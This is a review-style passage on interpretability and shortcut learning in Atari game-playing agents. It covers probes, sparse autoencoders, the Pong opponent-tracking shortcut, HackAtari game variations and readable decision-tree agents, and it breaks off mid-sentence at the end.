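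1. An agent plays, and the software stores each screen with the true value of the variable, such as the ball's horizontal position.
2. The researchers freeze the network they want to study, feed it the screens and record its activations *h*, here a list of 256 numbers.
3. They train a linear classifier on 35,000 frames to predict the variable from *h*. A byte has 256 possible values, so the classifier computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which gives a probability for each. Training changes only *W* and *b*.
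4. They test it on 10,000 other frames and calculate an F1 score, which is 1 if every prediction is right.

A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of the activations. If it succeeds, the activations already held the information in a simple form, and the classifier did not need several layers to work it out. A prediction that is off by one pixel is scored as just as wrong as one on the far side of the screen.

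Anand and colleagues mainly compared ways of training a network without rewards, so most of their results are not about agents. The table gives average F1 scores by type of variable. The first column shows the scores from always guessing the most common value, and the last shows those of a network trained directly on the labels. ST-DIM, their own method, trains a network to tell consecutive frames from unrelated ones.

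| Type of variable | Commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects, such as balls and missiles, were the hardest to read from every network. This is a problem for studying Pong or Breakout, where the ball matters most.

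In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed PPO agents that had trained for 50 million frames. The average F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same screens. The PPO agent's F1 score was lower in 20 of the 22 games, equal in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis. In Pong, the PPO agent averaged a perfect 21 points, but its F1 score was 0.09.

To return a shot, this agent needs an estimate of where the ball will arrive relative to its paddle, so the result doesn't show that it ignores the ball. It doesn't need the score or the exact value of each byte, and training may have discarded them. The information could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary, and finding out how general it is would require testing several agents per game.

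A probe can find the ball even in an untrained network, because random filters still pass on much of what is on the screen. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their initial random weights, so that only the later layers could learn. Two of three such agents scored over 18 points in Pong with sticky actions. A probing result therefore means little unless it is compared with the result for an untrained network.

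Comparing trained and untrained networks gives a different result when the input doesn't display the answer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that receives a list of moves in the board game Othello and predicts the next one. Probes could read the state of the board from the trained network but not from an untrained one. Othello-GPT has to compute the board from the moves, whereas an Atari agent's input shows most of the game's variables. Probing an Atari agent for something that no single frame shows, such as the ball's direction or where it will land, would be more revealing.

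### Does the agent use the information?

Even if training did produce the information, the output layer might not use it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes this point, citing earlier work by Hewitt and Liang, and lists methods that remove or alter information in a network to test whether the network uses it.

Suppose that a probe estimates the ball's horizontal position as *w* · *h*, where *w* is a list of weights. To change the estimate by an amount δ while changing the activations as little as possible, one replaces *h* with

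*h*′ = *h* + (δ / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If there are two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and the probe's weights are *w* = (3, 4), the probe's estimate is 10. To raise it by 5, we add 5/25 of *w*, which gives *h*′ = (2.6, 1.8) and an estimate of 15. The edited activations then go on to the output layer. If the agent uses this information to position its paddle, shifting the estimated ball position to the right should make the paddle go right. Setting δ = −*w* · *h* instead removes the information by making the estimate zero for every screen.

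If the agent uses the information a probe finds, editing that information should move the paddle in the predicted direction, and an equally large edit along a random direction in the activations should not. This comparison is needed because almost any large disturbance can change the agent's move. If removing the information has no effect, the agent may still be using a second copy that the probe missed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding probe directions to the activations of an agent for a box-pushing puzzle altered its behaviour over whole episodes, with randomly initialised probes as the comparison.

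*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applies probes and edits to the activations of IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems that learn to simulate a game so that an agent can practise inside the simulation. In Pong, linear probes explained 97% of the variation in the ball's position in IRIS and 98% in DIAMOND. In Breakout, shifting IRIS's activations along the probes' directions changed its predictions, and larger shifts produced larger changes (correlations of at least 0.96), so the predictions depend on those directions. But the changes were measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives their size but doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. These networks also predict what the game will do next, so the result doesn't show what determines an agent's choice of action.

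Norton intervened on the agents themselves by setting units to zero. The layer after the random filters had 64 units, but in Pong with sticky actions only 5 to 11 of them were active to any extent. With those switched off, the agent lost every game 21–0. The later layers get all their information about the screen through this layer, so switching off every active unit cuts them off from the screen. The reverse test, in which Norton kept the active units and switched off the rest, is more informative. The agents played about as well as before.

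Some Freeway agents also had a few active units, but switching these units off made no difference. In this game, an agent that always pushes the joystick up earns about 65% of the best possible score without using any information from the screen. Active units in such an agent may respond to the traffic, and a probe might even read car positions from them, but they don't affect how the agent plays.

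### Sparse autoencoders on Ms. Pac-Man

A probe can find only what someone has labeled, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find the network's own categories. They are based on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a particular pattern across many units, called a direction. Each unit then helps represent several concepts, so it is hard to interpret alone. In late 2026, interpretability researchers were disputing how far this holds in language models, with some arguing that most units have one main function. If they are right, and the same is true of game-playing agents, studying individual units may be enough.

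DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained one on a small DQN that averaged 2,227 points in Ms. Pac-Man, about as many as the 2015 DQN. The autoencoder takes the 512 activations *h* of the last hidden layer, expands them into 2,048 features *f*, and tries to reconstruct the original activations:

*f* = TopK(*W*₁(*h* − *b*) + *c*), *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*

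Training minimises the difference between *ĥ* and *h*. TopK keeps the 50 largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder represents each situation with at most 50 features. Ideally, these correspond to things a person can name. Because only the output layer follows, each feature changes the value of each action by a fixed amount per unit of activation.

Feature 55 was active in about 1% of frames, when the player was travelling left along the bottom of the maze. It raised the values of going up and carrying on, and lowered the value of turning back. Feature 1410 was active when the player was losing its last life, wherever this happened. It pushed the agent towards moving up and to the right, although the game ignores the joystick at that point.

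DuPlessie argues that the network learned the concept of losing the last life even though it brings no benefit in training. Recognising this loss can't improve the score, but it probably helps a DQN predict future reward, which is zero after the last life. A network that misses the loss will overestimate that reward. We should therefore expect a network that learns values to develop this feature, even without any broader understanding of the game.

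About 80% of the 2,048 features were dead, meaning they were never active in 1,000 test games. DuPlessie's *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, a later workshop paper, repeats the procedure with 24 DQNs, also on Ms. Pac-Man. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411, and 70–85% of the features were dead. In 17 of the 24 cases, the autoencoder had fewer live features than the layer's 512 units.

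In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) found that the best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, and agents with very few or very many did worse. A curve fitted to the 24 points explains 33% of the variation in score (p = 0.015). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be finding the "true" number of features that the game requires, estimated at about 400 to 550. The slides also list other possible explanations, including a bias against superposition in the DQNs and a failure of the autoencoders to generalise.

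There are reasons to doubt the first reading. Feature 63 was active in two unrelated situations, heading for a bonus pellet and chasing a ghost. If the autoencoder had over 1,000 features to spare, it is unclear why it didn't use a separate one for each. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* offers another explanation for dead features. It reports that 50–95% of features go unused for many networks, especially in biology and vision. It traces this to a few activations that are large for every input, which lock most features into inactivity before training begins. One could check whether the DQNs have such activations. If they do, the number of live features may reflect the scale of the activations more than the number of concepts in the game.

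Many dead features also make the live ones harder to interpret. If 50 features are active in each frame and only 400 are live, the average live feature is active in 12.5% of frames. DuPlessie considers features that are active in over 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many of the live features were active less often than that, and DuPlessie found most of these understandable, but not a large minority.

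### Does varied training make features easier to understand?

Several of the Ms. Pac-Man features are tied to places. Feature 55 corresponds to the bottom row of the maze, and feature 748, from the later study, was most active when the player left the bottom-right corner with a power-up. The diversity hypothesis, proposed in 2020, may explain why. Under this hypothesis, understandable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough. An agent that sees few situations can succeed by memorising them, using features that need not match anything a person would name. The hypothesis applies separately to each level of description. For example, a game might have varied object positions but unvaried rules.

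Researchers trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a non-Atari game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. They found features for coins, saws and enemies in the third of the agent's five convolutional layers. Most of these features were close to single channels of the network, so the choice between units and directions made little difference here.

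To test whether the agent used the features, they also edited the network's weights to erase one feature at a time. After they erased the saw feature, the share of levels the agent failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, that share was 32.2%. So the agent relied on the feature, but it must also have had another way of detecting saws.

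To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two people then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. These are averages over both agents and, for the features, both judges:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
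| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training performance did not show how they differed. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The trend is strong, but the judgements behind it are not very reliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features understandable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. Variety also did not make every method work, since artificial images made to excite a unit were still just clouds of colour.

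If the hypothesis is right, most Atari agents are poor candidates for this kind of analysis, because they train on one maze or one wall. We should still expect readable features for things that vary within a game. Seaquest's submarines appear at many heights and in many combinations, which fits with the submarine unit in the Ape-X agent. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man varies much less, which fits with features that mark a corner or a row. These are only a few examples, and they come from different methods and different agents. Rebuilt games such as those in JAXtari now make a direct test possible. Researchers could train some agents on the usual maze and others on thousands of mazes, then ask judges to compare the features without knowing which agents they came from.

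## Do high-scoring agents act for the reasons an observer would give?

An agent could return most shots in Pong by copying the opponent's paddle, because that paddle follows the ball. Anyone watching the agent win would probably assume that it follows the ball, because a person would have to. Both strategies can earn high scores and look much the same on video, so researchers have to change the game to tell them apart.

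### An agent that watches the opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The opponent's paddle lags slightly behind the ball, but its height is nearly as useful to the agent for deciding where to move its own paddle. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

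Researchers designed agents whose decisions a person can read as a chain of simple comparisons between objects. One of these agents chose its moves in Pong from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This raised the question of whether ordinary agents, which play from pixels, do the same.

Delfosse and colleagues tested this by hiding the opponent, which still played but no longer appeared on the screen. Their pixel-based PPO agents had won the normal game by about 16 points on average, but now their scores fell to about the level of random play. The readable agents did just as badly, and tests with DQN agents gave similar results.

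Saliency maps had given no hint of the problem. The maps for both PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and the two paddles, which is what one would expect of an agent that tracks the ball and aims past the opponent. But the opponent's paddle would also be bright if the agent were using it to work out where the ball is. (Greydanus and colleagues' map of a different Pong agent barely highlighted the ball as the agent lined up its shot, and they suspected that it had overfitted to the opponent.)

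Delfosse and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on how faithful such maps are. But the maps may have been accurate and viewers may have inferred the wrong reason from them, as seems to have happened with the tunnels in Breakout.

The readable agents were easy to correct. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, the agents won normal Pong by 17.5 points on average and could also play against a hidden opponent. In another experiment, agents rewarded for keeping their paddle near the ball's height didn't rely on the opponent either.

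### Holding the opponent still

A screen without an opponent never occurs in normal Pong, so an agent might fail on it just because the picture is unfamiliar. The LazyEnemy variation keeps all the objects visible, but the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent and moves again once the agent has returned the ball. This makes the opponent no harder to beat, but its paddle no longer shows where the ball is as the ball approaches the agent.

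Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, explain how they made this change. They couldn't edit the game's source code, which isn't openly available, so their software overwrites the console's memory while the game runs:

1. It needs the byte that controls the opponent's height. Bytes 21 and 50 both store this height, but a change to byte 50 has no effect, because the game doesn't use the new value and replaces it at the next step. A change to byte 21 moves the paddle.
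2. At each step, the software compares the ball's position with its previous position to find out which way the ball is going.
3. If the ball is going towards the agent, the software writes the height at which the opponent last hit the ball into byte 21, and the paddle stays there.
4. If the ball is going towards the opponent, the software leaves the byte alone.

They used the same technique on other games and trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, some on the original games and some on the changed ones. The table shows average scores for seven of the changes:

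| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on changed | Trained and tested on changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
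| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a control. Agents trained on the changed version of Pong did about as well as agents normally do, so the change doesn't make Pong harder to learn, and the original agents must have failed because of what they had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, agents scored nothing even after training on the changed version. Removing the dangers makes these games easier for a person who knows where to go, but an agent that learns only from reward must first come across some. Their zeros in the middle column are therefore poor evidence that the original agents relied on a shortcut.

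### The same score from different cues

Whether a Pong agent relies on the opponent depends partly on the form of its input. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on several versions of the screen. In some, they blacked out everything except the objects. In others, they also replaced each object with a plain box, or put each kind of object in a separate image. One agent received no image at all, only a list of object positions and other properties. All of them reached the maximum score in normal Pong:

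| Input | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects without the background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plain white boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each kind of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of objects and their properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

These agents scored about the same until the game changed. The agent that received a list of objects then did worst, even though its input is the easiest for a person to read. The list gives the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball as single numbers, and the agent can use either. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers, which process small patches of an image, make an agent more likely to use the ball because it bounces off the agent's own paddle.

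That can't be the whole explanation, since the agent with the ordinary screen also had convolutional layers. Pong's background is almost plain, so it isn't obvious why blacking it out should help so much. The result may also depend on the training run. For the agents with white boxes, the 95% confidence interval for the score against a still opponent ran from −2 to 20, so some of them may have relied on the opponent much more than others.

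### Earlier tests with changed games

Researchers were testing Atari agents on changed games well before anyone noticed the problem in Pong. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Amidar, where the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid. They argued that testing an agent in its training game mostly measures repetition, and they divided the possible situations into three sets:

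- *On-policy* states are those that the agent reaches through its own way of playing.
- *Off-policy* states are those that it could reach by playing differently. One can produce them by making the agent take a few random actions, or by letting a person or another agent play the first part of the game.
- *Unreachable* states make sense under the rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the normal start.

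In one example of an unreachable state, the game started with a single line segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward.

A low score alone might mean that a situation offers few points to any player, so Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's value estimate for a situation with the reward it went on to collect. A low estimate is correct when few points are available, but an agent that expects a lot and gets little has misjudged the situation.

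In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQNs for 50 million frames on the default settings of four games, then tested them on nine other mode and difficulty settings built into the games. The transferred agents had lower average scores than DQNs trained on those settings in eight of the nine cases. In Space Invaders with shields that slide from side to side, they scored 259, compared with 754 for agents trained on that mode. In one mode of Freeway, they made about 16 crossings, compared with 30.

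Researchers designed neither the games nor these settings, but some of the settings are harder than the default. Some add faster traffic or hide the bricks, for example, which would probably lower a person's score too. A lower score on a harder setting doesn't show that an agent was playing the original game for the wrong reasons.

### Making the games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to remove this ambiguity by testing agents on changes that should not make a game harder for people. If people do as well as before but an agent's score collapses, the difficulty of the changed game can't explain the drop. They conclude that the agents had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

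By then, HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games. The study used 32 variations of 17 games. Two of them illustrate the range:

- *StoppedCars* halts all the traffic in Freeway, so the player only needs to keep walking.
- *ShiftedShields* moves the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right, which many people wouldn't notice.

The agents included DQN, three of its relatives (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, several object-centric agents, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of a game. Agents normally trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, but some of the object-centric agents trained for only 40 million. Each agent's results come from three random seeds, with ten games per seed.

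The researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes for a possible bonus, and then played a changed version for 15 more. The paper's main text gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so the results are based on 128 people, or eight or nine per game.

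To compare players, Blüml and colleagues calculate the relative change in how far each one scores above random play:

change = [(*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)] / |*M* − *R*|

*M* is the player's score on the original game, and *R* is the score of random play. *M*′ and *R*′ are the corresponding scores on the changed game. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent stood still, so its change is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or about −85%. People improved from −15.2 to −12.2, a change of +55%.

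People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. IMPALA held up best among the pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its score on ten games. (One of the ten is Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62 but random play improved by more.) These are the raw scores for some of the games, before and after the change:

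| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle recoloured | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
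| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Object-centric agents coped well with changes of colour, as expected if their input leaves colour out. In Boxing, PPO agents that saw objects as plain boxes scored 96 whether or not the player was recoloured, whereas ordinary PPO agents fell from 99 to −1 when it was. But object-centric agents still failed under most changes to how a game works. In Freeway, the agents that saw plain boxes fell from 33 crossings to none when the cars were stopped.

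IMPALA's results are better than the paper's title suggests. Its average score over the 17 games stayed above the human reference even on the changed versions. This average excludes the best and worst quarters of the results, so it can be high even though IMPALA scored zero in several games. The human reference is a professional tester's score on the original game, and some changes make points easier to get. When Obelix replaces Asterix in the game Asterix, IMPALA's score rises from 3,543 to about 240,000, but the score from random play also rises about ninefold. Still, IMPALA kept most of its score in Pong, Freeway and Space Invaders, so not every pixel-based agent fails when the games are changed.

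Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may explain why it is more robust. But IMPALA also uses a different network from DQN, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents used DQN's network or one like IMPALA's. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the network from that of the training method.

### What does a fall in score show?

The argument from easier games addresses difficulty, but a change that makes a game easier for a person can also give a network unfamiliar input. In Breakout, PPO's score rose slightly, from 391 to 413, when the researchers turned all the bricks red, but fell to 4 when they turned the ball and paddle red. These networks receive brightness rather than colour, so a ball of a different brightness may be nearly invisible to them. An agent that loses track of the recoloured ball may well have been following the original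 one. In that case, an observer who said "it moves the paddle to meet the ball" would have given the right reason and only overestimated how well the agent can recognise a ball.

In Freeway, even the description of the failure is uncertain. PPO made 8 crossings in StoppedCars but 39 in "stop all cars edge", another variation that halts the traffic, while IMPALA made 35 in the first and 11 in the second. So it would be wrong to say that PPO can't handle stopped cars, or that IMPALA can. Where the cars stop probably matters. Since people can cross in StoppedCars just by walking up the screen, an agent that scores zero must be holding back. Perhaps it did learn to avoid cars, but only through a limited rule of waiting whenever one is close, which is sensible when cars move but leaves it waiting forever next to a parked one.

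The comparison with people also has problems. People already know that a parked car in Freeway won't hit them, and they recognise a ball whatever its colour, whereas an agent has learned only from its training game. Unlike the agents, the participants were also helped by a written description of the game. The example page for Freeway in the paper's appendix includes the line "All cars are stopped", although the consent form describes the changes as unknown.

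Participants also always played the changed version last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice on the original, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. In seven of the 13 games where they improved, including Pong, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. But the argument only requires that people don't get worse, and practice can hardly explain why their crossings in Freeway doubled. The percentages can also mislead readers about how well people played. In Pong, people lost badly in both versions, and PPO's score of −15 after its collapse is about what they scored in the original game.

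The study shows that a high score on an original game poorly predicts how well an agent will handle small changes, and that people with little practice usually handle them much better. Showing that an agent relies on a particular wrong cue requires changing that cue while keeping the rest of the game as similar as possible, then checking that the agent fails in the way the explanation predicts.

The evidence on Pong comes closest to showing that high-scoring agents can act for reasons an observer wouldn't give. The opponent's height predicts the ball's height almost perfectly, so an agent can track the opponent instead of the ball. Agents fail when the opponent disappears, and also when it stays visible but stops following the ball. Agents trained with a still opponent do well, so the changed game isn't too hard for them. Interpretable agents that never receive the opponent's position play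 well whether or not the opponent is there.

Unfamiliar combinations of ball and opponent positions may contribute to the failures against a still opponent, but they don't by themselves make an agent fail. In normal Pong, the ball is hardly ever near the top of the screen while the opponent is near the bottom, so a still opponent creates combinations that agents have rarely seen. The agents that saw objects without a background faced the same combinations and still scored 20.

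A more direct test would measure where the agent goes. If the opponent stands 40 pixels above the ball's path, an agent that copies the opponent should wait about 40 pixels too high, and its error should change when the researcher moves the opponent. If the strange picture has confused the agent instead, its errors should have no such pattern. The scores alone can't distinguish between these cases, but they do suggest that pixel-based agents do more than copy the opponent. A score of −15 means they still won about six points per game against a still opponent, while random play wins almost none.

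ShiftedShields is harder to interpret. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel and to 475 when they moved by three. PPO scored 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 with the one-pixel shift and 1,158 with the three-pixel shift. DQN's greater drop under the larger shift suggests that it depends on exactly where the shields are. It might use them to judge where to hide or when to fire through a gap, or the shifted edges might disturb its value estimates in some other way. Moving the shields one at a time, or moving the ship and the shields together, would help to distinguish these explanations.

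### When the observer has the wrong goal in mind

Observers can make a different kind of mistake with Kangaroo. According to the game's manual, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, and that their pixel-based agents never completed the level. *HackAtari* reports that punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the manual. Someone who sees an agent score over 13,000 points might therefore wrongly assume that it is good at rescuing the joey.

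In Kangaroo, an agent that punches monkeys is doing what its reward encourages. Removing the monkeys and falling coconuts removes the danger, but also the agent's main source of points, so we should expect it to score zero. People did better without the enemies because they had read what the game was about and could head for the joey. Similarly, in Seaquest, PPO fell from 1,836 points to zero without the enemies it normally shoots, while people improved from 2,626 to 12,192. In both games, the agent and the observer have different goals, so the agent's collapse doesn't show that it misread the screen.

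Changing the reward or the level's setup can lead agents to reach the joey. When Delfosse and colleagues gave their readable agents an extra reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level. *HackAtari* kept the original reward but removed the enemies and started the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey. PPO agents trained in this version learned to reach the joey.

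## Can an Atari agent's policy be put in a form people can read?

Researchers found the Pong shortcut because they had built agents whose decisions they could read. These agents base their decisions on things a person can name, like the distance between the ball and the paddle. The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then fit a readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, to its choices.

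### Agents that decide from named objects

SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), introduced by Delfosse and colleagues, break each decision into steps with readable results:

1. An extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, each with its category, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position. In the experiments, OCAtari read this list from the game's memory.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as the distance between two of them along one axis, or a single object's speed. People wrote these functions, so every number has a known meaning.
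3. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns by PPO to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm named VIPER (explained below) converts the network into a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at an action.

The tree is a copy of a network, but it replaces the network and plays the game itself. A reader can therefore see the rule that chooses the moves, even if it differs from the network's rule.

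In one Skiing situation, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A short rule for Pong might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

- If the ball is more than 4 pixels above the middle of the paddle, move up.
- If it is more than 4 pixels below, move down.
- Otherwise, stay.

The trees that relied on the shortcut compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's paddle instead of with the ball. A reader can easily spot the difference in a rule like this one because only one noun changes.

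A person can remove an unwanted concept by deleting it from the inputs and retraining the agent. Deleting the opponent from the object list also deletes every distance measured to it. Other things that can be deleted are a property such as colour, a whole type of relation, one relation between a particular pair of objects, or a useless joystick action. Editing the finished tree would be quicker, but it would leave a gap where the deleted test was.

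Readable concepts can also be used to define extra rewards, though these can lead to unintended behavior like any other reward. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this.

Trees depend on the relations more than networks do, because each test in a tree compares one number with a threshold. If the tree has the vertical distance from ball to paddle, it can check whether the ball is lower with one test. If it has only their two vertical positions, it must divide the ball's position into bands and use a different paddle threshold in each. The paddle's vertical position in Pong varies over 156 pixels, so a comparison accurate to 4 pixels would take about 39 bands. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games,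 while the small networks did noticeably worse only on Seaquest.

### How well do readable agents play?

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and pixel-based PPO agents for 20 million frames each. "Guided" agents had some concepts removed by a person and, in some games, extra rewards. The last column gives pixel-based agents trained with older settings, without sticky actions and with the usual limit on rewards:

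| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | PPO from pixels | PPO from pixels, older settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
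| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

They conclude that SCoBots at least match pixel-based agents on all nine games. The evidence for Asterix and Kangaroo doesn't fully support this, because pixel-based agents did far better on those games with the older settings. The main comparison didn't limit rewards for either kind of agent, which may have held back the pixel-based agents in games with large scores. The unguided agents also seem to be the small networks before their conversion to trees.

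Guidance helped most in Skiing, where it raised the score from worse than random play to 83% on the human-normalised scale. But in Boxing it lowered the score by 28 points, so a person who removes concepts that look unimportant can remove useful ones.

Some researchers write policies as logic rules or programs. NUDGE, a 2023 method, uses a trained network to guide the search for logic rules about objects. Blüml and colleagues note that such policies have transferred to settings with different types and numbers of objects, which makes sense because a rule about "an enemy" applies to any enemy. INTERPRETER, published by Kohler and others in 2024, turns a policy into a tree-shaped program that people can edit. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it showed that compact trees can play well if they are given distances along a single axis. Rules can only use concepts in their vocabulary, so some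 newer systems combine logic rules with a neural policy, which is as hard to read as before.

### Is a masked screen readable?

The masked Pong screens in the previous section come from OCCAM (object-centric attention via masking), a method from Blüml and colleagues. An ordinary convolutional network still chooses the actions.

OCCAM simplifies the input but doesn't make the policy readable. A masked agent can't be reacting to the background, which rules out some explanations. But in Pong, both paddles and the ball remain visible, and the mask doesn't show which of them the network uses.

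The masks make agents more robust to changes in appearance, but can make them less robust to changes in layout. When the ball and paddle in Breakout were a different colour, the ordinary agent's score fell from 290 to 52, while the score of the agent with white boxes fell only from 360 to 349. In Riverraid, where the player flies a jet along a river, masking hides the riverbanks, yet masked agents scored about 8,000, slightly more than the ordinary agent. On a straight river, their scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the ordinary agent still scored 6,689. The masked agents had probably memorised where the banks were, since they couldn't see them.

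In Ms. Pac-Man, the ordinary agent scored 3,174, while the agent with a separate image for each category scored 7,188 without seeing the maze. Someone watching the second agent turn at a corner would naturally assume that it saw the wall.

### Copying a trained network

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it playing and fit a decision tree to its choices, but small errors add up. If the tree matches the network on 98% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 decisions, or a few seconds of play, without a mismatch. One wrong move may lead to a situation the network never reached, so the recordings don't show what to do next.

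VIPER, introduced by Bastani and others in 2018, deals with this by letting the copy play:

1. Record the network's play and fit a decision tree to it.
2. Let the tree play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the network what it would do in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to the enlarged data, and repeat.

VIPER also samples situations more often when a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's score. A small tree can't reproduce every choice, so it should get the important ones right. In Pong, a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses a point, but the agent can usually correct one made while the ball is travelling away.

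Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, point out that methods like VIPER need continuous access to the original network. Their alternative learns from a fixed set of recordings and uses the network's advantages to decide which choices matter most. They tested it on simple control tasks and financial trading, not on Atari, but their analysis also helps to show how much agreement is needed to guarantee a good score. If *J* is the expected discounted reward, then

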